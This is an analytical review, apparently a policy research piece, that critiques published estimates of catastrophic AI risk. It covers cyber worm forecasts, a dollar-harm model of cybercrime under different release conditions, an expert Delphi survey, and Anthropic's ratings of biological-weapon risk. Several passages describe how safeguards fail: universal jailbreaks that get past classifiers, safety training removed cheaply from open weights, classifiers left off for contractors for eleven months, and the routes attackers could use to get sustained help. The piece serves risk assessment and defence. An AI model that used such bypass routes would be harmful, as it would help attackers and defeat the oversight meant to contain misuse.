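Those dates now look late. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it says produced 181 working exploits from a set of known browser flaws. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti don't think their threshold has been met, partly because Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organizations. That limited release resembles the survey's head start for defenders, except that Anthropic didn't promise to publish the weights after four months. Halstead and Righetti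 find it hard to rule out that an open version of such a model, without safeguards, would meet the threshold.

The forecast period has less than three months left, but its outcome will be only weak evidence about which group's estimate was better. The probability of a year without a $10 billion worm is 88% if the experts' baseline of 12% is correct and 95% if the superforecasters' 5% is correct. Someone who started out equally confident in the two figures would be 52% confident in the superforecasters' figure after a year without such a worm. It would take about 30 such years in a row to favour 5% over 12% by ten to one. A $10 billion worm would be stronger evidence, but would still leave the same person only about 71% confident in the experts' figure.

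It can also take years to establish whether a worm's costs have passed $10 billion. The academic study of NotPetya's costs appeared in a journal in 2023, six years after the attack, and Halstead and Righetti's own estimates of its cost still range from below $10 billion to above it.

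## Expected cyber harm under different release conditions

Halstead and Righetti asked how much two release policies would lower the risk from worms, but didn't express the answer in dollars. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published by Anterola, Ball and colleagues in July 2026, estimates the dollar damage a model would add each year through cybercrime in general under five release conditions, from open weights to use only inside the company. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, its central estimates are $67.9 billion a year with public access and $0.32 billion with access limited to vetted users. The difference between these two figures comes entirely from multipliers that were assumed, not measured.

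### The formula

The paper borrows a six-step method from SaferAI and divides cybercrime into ten kinds of attack. The harm that AI adds in a year is:

Added harm = s × Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage in dollars from a successful attempt. The subscript AI marks values with AI, the subscript 0 marks baseline values, and Σ sums over the ten kinds of attack. The exposure multiplier, s, is the added harm under a given release condition divided by the added harm under public access. It is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. In the full calculation, s also depends on the attacker's skill.

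Anterola and colleagues simplify this in practice by assuming that AI doesn't help existing attempts or change the damage per success, h₀. In their model, AI only adds attempts, equal to a fraction q of the baseline number N₀, which succeed at the rate P_AI. The harm added by each kind of attack is then q × N₀ × P_AI × h₀.

### Half a trillion dollars a year

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates baseline cybercrime damages at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total has three parts.

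The first is about $200 billion in losses to businesses and other organizations, which Lukosiute and colleagues extrapolate from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the survey, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack within a year, 16% of those suffered some harm, and the worst incident cost each harmed business £8,260 on average. Averaged across all businesses in the country, this comes to $726 each. They triple this figure to allow for other incidents, a multiplier they call a subjective judgement, and scale it up to the public sector and the world.

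Individuals lose roughly another $200 billion, according to an estimate based on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The remaining $100 billion is spending on prevention. The total excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

The figure for individuals may be too low. The American survey covered only six crimes, which make up 14% of all cybercrime against individuals according to the table of inputs. But the formula in the same table divides by 30%, an earlier estimate of that share. Dividing by 14% gives about $440 billion, which would raise the overall total to roughly $740 billion. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), cites a similar estimate of more than $442 billion stolen by scammers worldwide in 2024–25. Both totals are well inside the 90% interval.

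The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. This is a lower bound because it covers mostly American victims and direct losses, and a former head of the FBI's complaint centre said only 10% to 12% of victims file a complaint. Multiplying by 10 to account for unreported crimes and by 3.8 to account for the rest of the world gives $631 billion.

Reported losses then rose to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The same scaling gives a crude estimate of $793 billion, about $160 billion more than the year before. That increase is more than twice the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on total damage are too poor to show AI's effect directly.

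### The central calculation

Anterola and colleagues measure capability with a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in two, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview's 60% as the success rate for AI-assisted attacks on large companies. The other success rates and all the estimates of extra attempts are their own assumptions.

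| Kind of attack | Attempts a year, baseline | Damage per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
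| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Four kinds by the most capable attackers | about 3,300 | $50 million to $10 billion | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |
| Total, public access | | | | | $67.9 billion |

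For phishing, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. If 12% of them succeed, 1.92 million more victims lose $10,000 each, or $19.2 billion in all. The total for all ten kinds of attack is equivalent to a 14% increase in the baseline.

Only the two rows about large firms depend on the cyber range. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, and one at GPT-5.5's level would add $55.9 billion. The estimate therefore depends much more on guesses about phishing and fraud than on the cyber range, which is meant to measure capability.

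Assuming that existing attackers gain nothing from AI also lowers the estimate of added harm. If they too achieved the success rates in the first six rows, the added harm would rise to about $164 billion.

The FBI's first count of AI-related scams gives a rough check on the $49.9 billion figure. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* puts reported losses at $893 million in 2025. Scaling this up like the other FBI figures gives about $34 billion worldwide, which is the same order of magnitude. But some of those scams would have happened without AI, and many victims can't tell whether a scammer used it.

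### Five release conditions

The next table gives the added harm for each release condition at the central baseline and at both ends of the baseline's interval. Each column assumes a different level of current cybercrime, and the range across columns is not a credible interval for the added harm.

| Release condition | Before or after mitigation | Multiplier | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
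|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Before | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | Before | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | After | 0.45–0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | After | 0.001–0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | After | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

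Adding the baseline gives the residual risk, which is about $539 billion a year with safety filters and the central baseline.

Anterola and colleagues calculate each multiplier by multiplying the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's capability that remains, how much an attacker can use it, and the chance that misuse escapes detection. They then add an amount for leaks, such as stolen weights. For vetted access, they assume that about 1% of low-skill criminals get in but nearly all state hackers do, because states can pose as legitimate customers. The combined multiplier for state attackers is still only 0.09. If leaks are small, the other three factors together must cut the risk from an admitted state hacker by a factor of about 11.

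The paper calls the multipliers "uncited author priors". Replacing them with measurements would require data on how often identity checks fail, jailbreaks succeed, criminals take over accounts and thieves obtain a model's weights. Some of this information may not be public.

There is evidence that open weights make safeguards easier to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. That supports a multiplier above 1, but doesn't show whether it should be 2 or 10, or whether it should be the same for a novice and a state.

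The $0.32 billion estimate for vetted users is especially sensitive to its assumptions. Attacks on large firms account for about half of it, and their multiplier is 0.009. Raising that multiplier to 0.05 would bring the total to $1.05 billion, just above the paper's $1 billion benchmark. To stay below the benchmark, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This requirement ranges from 0.7% to 7% across the baseline's 90% interval. Anterola and colleagues present these percentages as targets for an audit and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet them.

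### How much the assumptions matter

The public-access figure never falls below $1 billion in the published checks. Varying the baseline, the largest uncertainty tested, moves the figure between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. Another check accounts for defenders using AI to stop phishing, fraud and other common attacks. The total falls to $43.1 billion if defenders prevent half the harm that AI adds through these attacks, and to $18.25 billion if they prevent all of it.

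That check considers defensive AI only up to the point where it cancels the harm AI adds. Defensive AI could also prevent attacks that would have happened without AI, so AI could reduce cybercrime overall. Lukosiute and colleagues leave this possibility open, although they expect small firms and poorer countries to benefit less from better defences.

The success rate of attacks on large firms is also in doubt. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4%, compared with 60% from the cyber range. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% would lower the public-access figure only to about $52 billion.

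None of the checks varies the multipliers, and no Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainties. Anterola and colleagues therefore confine their strong claims to public access. That result is robust largely because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the baseline. The added harm would stay below $1 billion only if AI increased the number of attempts by no more than about 0.3% for any kind of attack, instead of by as much as 20%. Almost any publicly available model that is useful to criminals would fail this test, so the result does little to identify which models are unusually dangerous.

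### What the laws count

The $1 billion benchmark comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025). The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. California's definition sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

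The incident must also involve loss of control, crime committed autonomously by AI, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the summary in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Using a chatbot to write phishing emails wouldn't normally qualify, however much such fraud costs in total.

Anterola and colleagues recognize that their annual totals don't show whether any single incident would meet the legal threshold. In their table of inputs, only two kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion in damage per success: critical infrastructure disruption and national-scale compromise. Under public access, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year across these two categories, or roughly one every 380 years.

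That figure isn't reliable either, because the baseline for the same two categories is 7.2 successes a year, each costing at least $3 billion. The past attacks that Halstead and Righetti reviewed fall far short of that rate. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for the ten kinds of attack to make the total $500 billion, and they say the individual rows aren't independent findings.

An annual total fits the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI better. Lukosiute and colleagues report that the code lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk, which developers must model, assess and mitigate. They argue that this wording could cover a large increase in small attacks as well as a single catastrophe.

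### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues begin the same calculation for biological attacks, with harm measured in casualties, but they give no values for the number of attempts or the casualties from a success. They argue that estimates for cybercrime can be corrected using breach reports and tests on simulated networks. In biology, nobody can observe any of the three inputs, because there are effectively no sophisticated modern attacks to count, nobody has seen a complete attack succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts could refine the estimates, but there is no record of events to check them against.

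They also identify two missing pieces of evidence. One is a test that covers a whole biological attack, that several organizations have validated, and on which leading models don't already score near the maximum. The other is an expert elicitation, accepted by different companies, that gives a probability for each stage with and without AI.

Existing studies meet only some of these requirements. In a 2024 study, the research organization RAND compared teams with and without AI, but it graded whole attack plans and didn't estimate a probability for each stage. Anthropic's trials come closer to covering a whole attack. Claude Opus 4 raised scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, the results have no confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat them.

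Anterola and colleagues suggest that help with planning may make little difference while the hands-on stages remain hard. The absolute probability of success does change little, but when the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the overall chance. Doubling even a tiny probability matters if the result could be millions of deaths. Anterola and colleagues also point out that attackers may have several ways through a stage, in which case counting only one understates the risk.

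Righetti had much the same evidence but still published an estimate. His 90% interval for his main AI scenario before mitigation was 0.15% to 13% a year. Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability supports his decision to publish.

Whether to publish such a number depends partly on how it will be used. Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard for every company, but an auditor couldn't verify that a model had crossed a threshold based on Righetti's inputs. A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards has to act without that kind of proof, so even the low end of his interval, roughly a one-in-700 chance of an epidemic each year, is useful to it.

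Cybercrime also differs less from biology than the paper implies by declining to give a dollar figure for biology alone. Cybercrime has a measured, if very uncertain, total, but the ten sets of inputs and the release multipliers are largely guesswork. By the standard it applies to biology, the paper also has little basis for a dollar figure on vetted access.

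## A Delphi study that asked for catastrophe probabilities after mitigation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, with and without further mitigation. For the category that covers weapons and cyberattacks, the average answer was 21% without further mitigation and 12% with it. Both figures are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for epidemics, but the survey's category covers a much broader set of outcomes.

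### The panel and its three rounds

The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited experts by emailing people from a database it had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching professional networks, and letting people volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people invited by email or on a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey. Up to 109 others came through the form or the networks.

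Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers and risk managers from large companies. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

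The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw the group's figures and one another's anonymous reasons. Of the 272 who started, 214 finished all three rounds.

Participants rated a risk's severity only if they claimed expertise in it. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people claimed expertise, so at most that many contributed to the 21% and 12% figures.

### What counted as a catastrophe

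MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the survey question on its dashboard. Respondents spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely each is "to occur from" a given risk over the next five years. The level definitions cover ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here for the top three levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
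| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The researchers told respondents to use the highest level that applied, so an outcome counted as a catastrophe if any one kind of harm was catastrophic. A power failure across several countries or a global loss of privacy qualified, even if nobody died. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit no level, and one respondent asked where to put them.

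### Before and after "pragmatic mitigations"

Under the first scenario, business as usual, organizations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Existing refusal training and classifiers presumably stay in place, so the 21% is already an estimate of the risk that remains after those safeguards. The study has no scenario without safeguards or without AI.

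The second scenario assumes only that "organizations & governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". It doesn't specify classifiers, restricted access, DNA screening or any other measure.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, 2025–2030, with existing measures (95% confidence interval) | After further mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
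| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average probability was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. After mitigation, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The other 19 fell to between 5% and 10%, including the two remaining categories closest to cyber risk (fraud and scams, and attacks on AI systems).

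"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both categories, as Saeri and colleagues point out, so the two probabilities can't be added.

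The researchers kept the mitigation scenario short because a more specific one, such as one that named a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result, and the written comments suggest they did. One respondent listed limits on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. Another, writing about cyberattacks, expected attackers and defenders to reach a rough balance once both had AI. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore can't be attributed to any particular safeguard, and a developer couldn't use it to estimate how much its own classifiers reduce risk.

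Mitigation also had a similar effect across very different risks. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines average severity as the mean of the levels from 1 to 5, each weighted by its share of the points. Mitigation lowered this score by 0.36 to 0.53 for every risk reported, from discrimination to weapons. Respondents may have taken off a standard amount for "some mitigation" without working out what it would do in each case. One respondent raised a similar worry about the scenarios, asking how much cognitive bias lay behind "a shift of a round number like 5-10%".

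### As an annual rate

If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years means a yearly chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1%. Similarly, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, and 12% is about 2.5%. If AI becomes more dangerous over the period, the yearly chance would be lower at first and higher by 2030.

A yearly chance of 2.5% means one catastrophe every 40 years on average. If the 12% referred only to events that kill more than a million people, it would imply at least 25,000 expected deaths a year after mitigation. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in the half-century to 2019. AI could make the future very different from the past, but a forecast this high needs strong evidence, and the survey didn't require respondents to give any.

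The probabilities are even harder to believe when combined. If the risks were independent, the figures after mitigation would imply a chance of about 80% or more of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked for a joint probability. Some of the categories also overlap, so one disaster could count several times. The separate averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe should be 12% or more.

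### A hundred billion dollars or a million deaths

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold, especially if losses add up over five years. One respondent read it as $20 billion a year and wrote that losses from cyberattacks that already involve AI far exceed that amount. The question allows this reading because it asks about harm over the whole period and doesn't require the losses to come from a single event.

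On that reading, a catastrophe is close to certain. Lukosiute and colleagues put all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so AI would need to account for only 4% of that to reach the threshold. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate for one highly capable, publicly available model is about $340 billion over five years, or $197 billion with safety filters. By these estimates, the panel's 21% and 12% are far too low.

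For someone who pictures a single disaster, $100 billion is an extreme loss, not far below Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound of $150 billion for a worm. The annual rates in the previous section only make sense if the loss comes from a single disaster, because a total that builds up steadily has no annual probability.

Saeri and colleagues had noticed part of the problem, and raised the threshold from the $10 billion used in their pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. But another respondent pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would still be "catastrophic", even in a future that was good overall. This may be one reason why unemployment and environmental harm came out so close to weapons.

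The study also sets no baseline. One respondent, commenting on a different risk, asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The loss from a fraud that used AI but would have succeeded without it counts only under the first method.

### Averages that may describe nobody

The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, but Saeri and colleagues report means. Suppose 15% of respondents give a 100% chance that AI-assisted cybercrime will pass $100 billion, and everyone else gives 7%. The mean is then 21% and the median is 7%.

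The real answers were probably similarly uneven. If all 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks answered, the width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With a mean of 21% and no answers below zero, a spread that large requires some answers far above the mean and many below it. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level.

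### A category that mixes weapons and malware

The study puts lethal autonomous weapons, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cheaper malware in one category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Each expert gave one set of answers for the whole category, whether they were a virologist or a cybercrime specialist who knew nothing about virology.

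The category also includes war. In a comment on dangerous capabilities, one respondent cited AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine and estimated that they had caused 1,000 to 100,000 additional casualties. Righetti's model of lone attackers and Halstead and Righetti's survey on worms both exclude such deaths. The biological share of the 12% cannot be calculated, because a respondent worried only about cybercrime or only about drones could give the same number as one worried about epidemics.

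### The form and the people who filled it in

Respondents had to divide 100 points among five severity levels, and people given a fixed set of options tend to assign something to each. Someone with no firm view who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the 21% average for weapons and cyberattacks. But this can't explain the whole result, because an even spread would produce an average severity of 3, and the average for that category was 3.49. Very small probabilities are also awkward to express in this format. The form evidently accepted fractions, since one respondent gave a level 0.1%, but people think of 5 or 10 points more readily than 0.3.

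The survey was also long. Participants didn't have to assess the severity of all 24 risks, but the average participant claimed expertise in about eight. For each risk, the survey asked for two sets of five severity figures, plus ratings of seven kinds of organization or user and 14 economic sectors. Someone who answered everything for eight risks would have entered about 300 numbers.

Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, perhaps especially in their own specialities. They also note that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and their panel wasn't selected for forecasting skill. In the survey on worms, the experts' probabilities were two to three times the superforecasters'. Dividing 12% by two or three still leaves about 4% to 6%, so the choice of panel probably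 explains only part of the high figure.

The broader survey gives some support to the ranking but not to the probabilities. All 272 participants, whatever their expertise, could name the three risks that concerned them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen most often, by 26.8%.

### Two comparisons with outside standards

Saeri and colleagues defend their numbers by saying that they broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For a figure of 12%, a factor of ten either way covers 1.2% to 100%. The platform question they cite also has a lower threshold, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses from AI, compared with 1 million deaths in their own study. They mention that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

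Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The two they cite are American guidelines for dam safety. The argument is persuasive for an event that kills a million people, and even a probability a tenth as large would be alarming. But the panel's estimates also cover financial losses that may already be happening, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. A regulator applying a safety limit like those for dams would need a separate probability for deaths, which the survey didn't collect.

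## Ratings instead of probabilities from AI developers and RAND

Anthropic knows far more about its own safeguards than any outside panel does, but it describes the remaining risk mainly in words. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. Neither rating comes with a probability, an expected number of deaths or a forecast period. Anthropic published a second report in August, which gives some probabilities for novel weapons, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

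Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Righetti's model covers any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A "very low" risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't necessarily contradict his estimate of about 1% a year before mitigation.

### Known weapons

The first of Anthropic's two weapons scenarios involves individuals or small groups with modest resources who use a model to make an existing type of weapon. Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It thinks chemical attackers would have to strike many times to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to catch them. Anthropic cites Righetti's study as preliminary evidence that AI could make such attacks materially more likely, but doesn't adopt his figures.

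Anthropic's older and smaller models have basic protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and it considers their risk small because they can't help an attacker much. For stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which have ASL-3 protections, the rating depends on the safeguards, so "very low but not negligible" describes their risk after mitigation.

The best evidence of what a model could do without safeguards is a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards off scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, because it reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 protections. As a result, there is no comparable measure of how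 much the strongest model would help an attacker if its safeguards failed.

The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers. Anthropic also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and says that more than 100 of these hackers have been active in an average month since May 2025. Contractors search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Security controls protect the model weights from most thieves, but not from sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

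Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the classifiers. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people have them. Anthropic is also willing to provide unfiltered models to any authorized user of classified US government networks, and notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic argues that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak that works once, or that makes the model much less competent, wouldn't be enough, so the company worries most about a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact and that anyone can find with an internet search. Many such jailbreaks exist for models that rely on refusal training alone.

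Since May 2025, Anthropic hasn't learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. Hackers and outside testers have found some privately. By February, the company had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

Anthropic first stated in its May 2025 report on safeguards that it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This is the nearest thing to a probability in this argument, but it measures how often a safeguard fails, not how likely an attack is.

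Taken at face value, the figure isn't very reassuring. One day in five to ten is 18 to 36 days in a six-month project. If a novice can use three answers a day, as Clymer and colleagues assume, they could get 54 to 108 answers on those days. Anthropic thinks an attacker needs about that many, though the attacker would have to notice each jailbreak in time and save the answers. The case for a very low rating therefore has to depend on the true frequency being lower, as the words "or less" allow, on jailbreaks making the model less competent, and on the fact that no public jailbreak is known since May 2025.

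Anthropic lists seven other ways attackers could get sustained help, which it considers less likely. They could find a jailbreak themselves, buy one, steal a trusted customer's access, steal the weights, use a copy that someone else stole, or ask questions that look harmless. Anthropic redacted the seventh. Without a probability for each route, readers can't tell whether the combined chance is negligible. For example, if each route had a 2% chance of being open to a given attacker, and the seven were independent, the chance that at least one was open would be 13%.

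Anthropic also acknowledges that its central assumption could be wrong, because an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The company thinks such an attack is less likely to work, but it has less confidence in its safeguards against one.

### Novel weapons

Novel weapons get a higher rating than known ones, even though Anthropic thinks they are much harder to make. The threat is a moderately well-resourced team, perhaps including experts, that creates something far more damaging than COVID-19. The team would have to start a weapons programme, succeed, and then release the weapon deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

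Safeguards play little part in this rating. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop people making known weapons and hadn't extended them to every use that could help with novel ones. Extending them might block valuable medical research, and the company isn't sure that society would benefit overall. The February rating is based on Opus 4.6's limited capabilities, so it is closer to an estimate of risk before mitigation than after it.

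The evidence about those limits was mixed. In one trial, experts with doctorates used a model to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the protocols contained 5.6 critical errors on average. Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would rule out a dangerous level of ability. But Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology where people with doctorates scored 0.14. Anthropic calls that test a weak signal because nobody knows what score would indicate danger.

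By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold's definition from AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports. Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but don't meet the new definition. They may well have met the old one. The rating stayed at low, with substantial uncertainty.

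### The probabilities for novel weapons

Zvi gives the ranges that Anthropic uses in August to explain why it considers a catastrophe with a novel weapon unlikely.

| Step | Range reported by Zvi |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor makes an attempt | 1–10% |
| An attempt produces a weapon much worse than COVID-19 | 1–10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon | 5–20% per decade |
| Catastrophe, all actors together | From 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade |

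Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Ten actors would turn these into 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, the two ends of the overall range. Zvi asks how many threat actors Anthropic has in mind, and the answer seems to be about ten.

The range runs from 0.0005% a year to 2% per decade, or about 0.2% a year, which is 400 times higher. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.01% a year, or one catastrophe in 10,000 years. Zvi's account doesn't state what safeguards the figures assume, so they can't count as estimates of risk either before or after mitigation. The figures also don't separate the risk that AI adds from the risk of a weapons programme that doesn't use it.

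Zvi thinks the ranges are too low. In February, Anthropic cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of only 1% to 10% that a given actor tries. He also considers 5% to 20% per decade too low for the chance of use or release, given the history of accidents. And he objects to treating 0.2% a year as a high estimate when Anthropic admits it is so uncertain about the threat.

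These objections matter because even a small probability of catastrophe implies a great deal of expected harm. According to Zvi, Anthropic expects such a catastrophe to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. Its February report quotes an estimate of 7 million to 13 million excess deaths from that pandemic, so a catastrophe ten times worse would kill 70 million to 130 million people. The word "low" covers annual probabilities with very different expected tolls: 140,000 to 260,000 deaths a year at 0.2%, 7,000 to 13,000 at 0.01%, and 350 to 650 at 0.0005%, the bottom of the range.

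### The risk from one company and from all of them

Anthropic applies each rating both to the risk its models add beyond the risk from other developers' systems and to the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February, the company said the same rating held in both cases.

The industry-wide version addresses a problem in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, where each of ten developers can truthfully say that its own assistant adds almost no risk. But it assumes that every company has Anthropic's safeguards, when some have weaker ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor's poorly protected model adds 500 expected deaths a year, and Anthropic's adds 10 more, because most attackers use the competitor's. If every company had Anthropic's safeguards, AI would add 50 in total. Anthropic could call both the 10 and the 50 very low, even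 though the AI systems actually available add 510.

The example is plausible, given how cheaply FAR.AI's testers got past the safeguards of two competing models. Anthropic also concedes that its progress may help other developers build dangerous systems without matching safeguards, for instance if they train on its models' answers. The company treats this as a caveat and doesn't include it in its ratings.

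### Eleven months without classifiers

In August, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers hadn't blocked anything on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers in Anthropic's scenario for known weapons.

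Anthropic published the February report while this gap was open. In a footnote, it had written that having the classifiers down would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, although worse, and that it expected such periods to be rare. The classifiers were down for these contractors for eleven months. Anthropic now says it should have rated the February risk from known weapons as low, not very low.

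| Type of risk | February 2026 rating | August 2026 rating | Before or after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low but not negligible | After, for the stronger models |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Closer to before, in February |
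| Cyber misuse | None | None | |

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the contractors' inputs for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That result is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain no misuse, the whole set could still contain about 35 cases at the 95% confidence level. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognizing dangerous questions.

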